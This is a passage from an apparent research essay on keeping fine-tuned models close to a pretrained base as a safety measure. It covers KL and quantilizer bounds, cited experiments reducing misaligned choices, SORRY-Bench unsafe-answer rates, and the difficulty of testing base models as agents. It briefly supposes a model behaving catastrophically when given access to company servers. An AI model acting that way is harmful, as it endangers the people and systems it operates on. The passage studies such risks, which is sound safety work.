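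A developer can improve the base before relying on it. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, training on documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices much rarer in the base model. Such documents might also change a predictor's estimate of what an AI author will do. How much this helps depends on the kind of limit used to keep the model close to the base. Making a catastrophe ten times rarer in the base lowers a quantilizer's bound on its probability by a factor of ten, but adds only about 1.2 nats to the divergence needed to raise that probability to one half.

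The reference can also be a fine-tuned model. OLMo 3's pretrained base gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, and supervised instruction tuning reduced this to 3.0%. Reward training anchored to the tuned model would therefore start from a much safer distribution, but that safety comes from fine-tuning and extends only to what the fine-tuning covered.

A model can also improve while staying close to its starting weights. Latif and colleagues trained a reasoning model to be safer with only 30 prompts, using a penalty that pulled the weights 0.5% of the way back to their starting values at every step. The model produced less unsafe output and largely kept its mathematical ability. They note that a limit on distance restricts improvement as much as harm, so it does not guarantee safety.

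### Acting in unfamiliar settings

Safety is hardest to establish when a model acts through tools over many steps. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often pretrained base models behave catastrophically as agents. Latif and colleagues tested answers to chat requests, and Tice and colleagues asked questions that did not require their models to act. The silent teacher did act over many turns, but in a conversation where little could go wrong.

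A KL limit doesn't ensure that a fine-tuned model stays close to its base outside the training prompts, because training code measures divergence only on those prompts. A model can match its base on mathematics problems and still differ from it when given access to a company's servers. Even perfect agreement would help only if the base behaved well with that access, and pretraining text contains few records of an AI system operating such servers.

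Testing a base model as an agent is also difficult. The model may treat the task description as text to continue and fail to use the tools properly, so a low rate of harm would mostly reflect incompetence. Fine-tuning it to use the tools would make the test more informative, but the model being tested would no longer be the base model.
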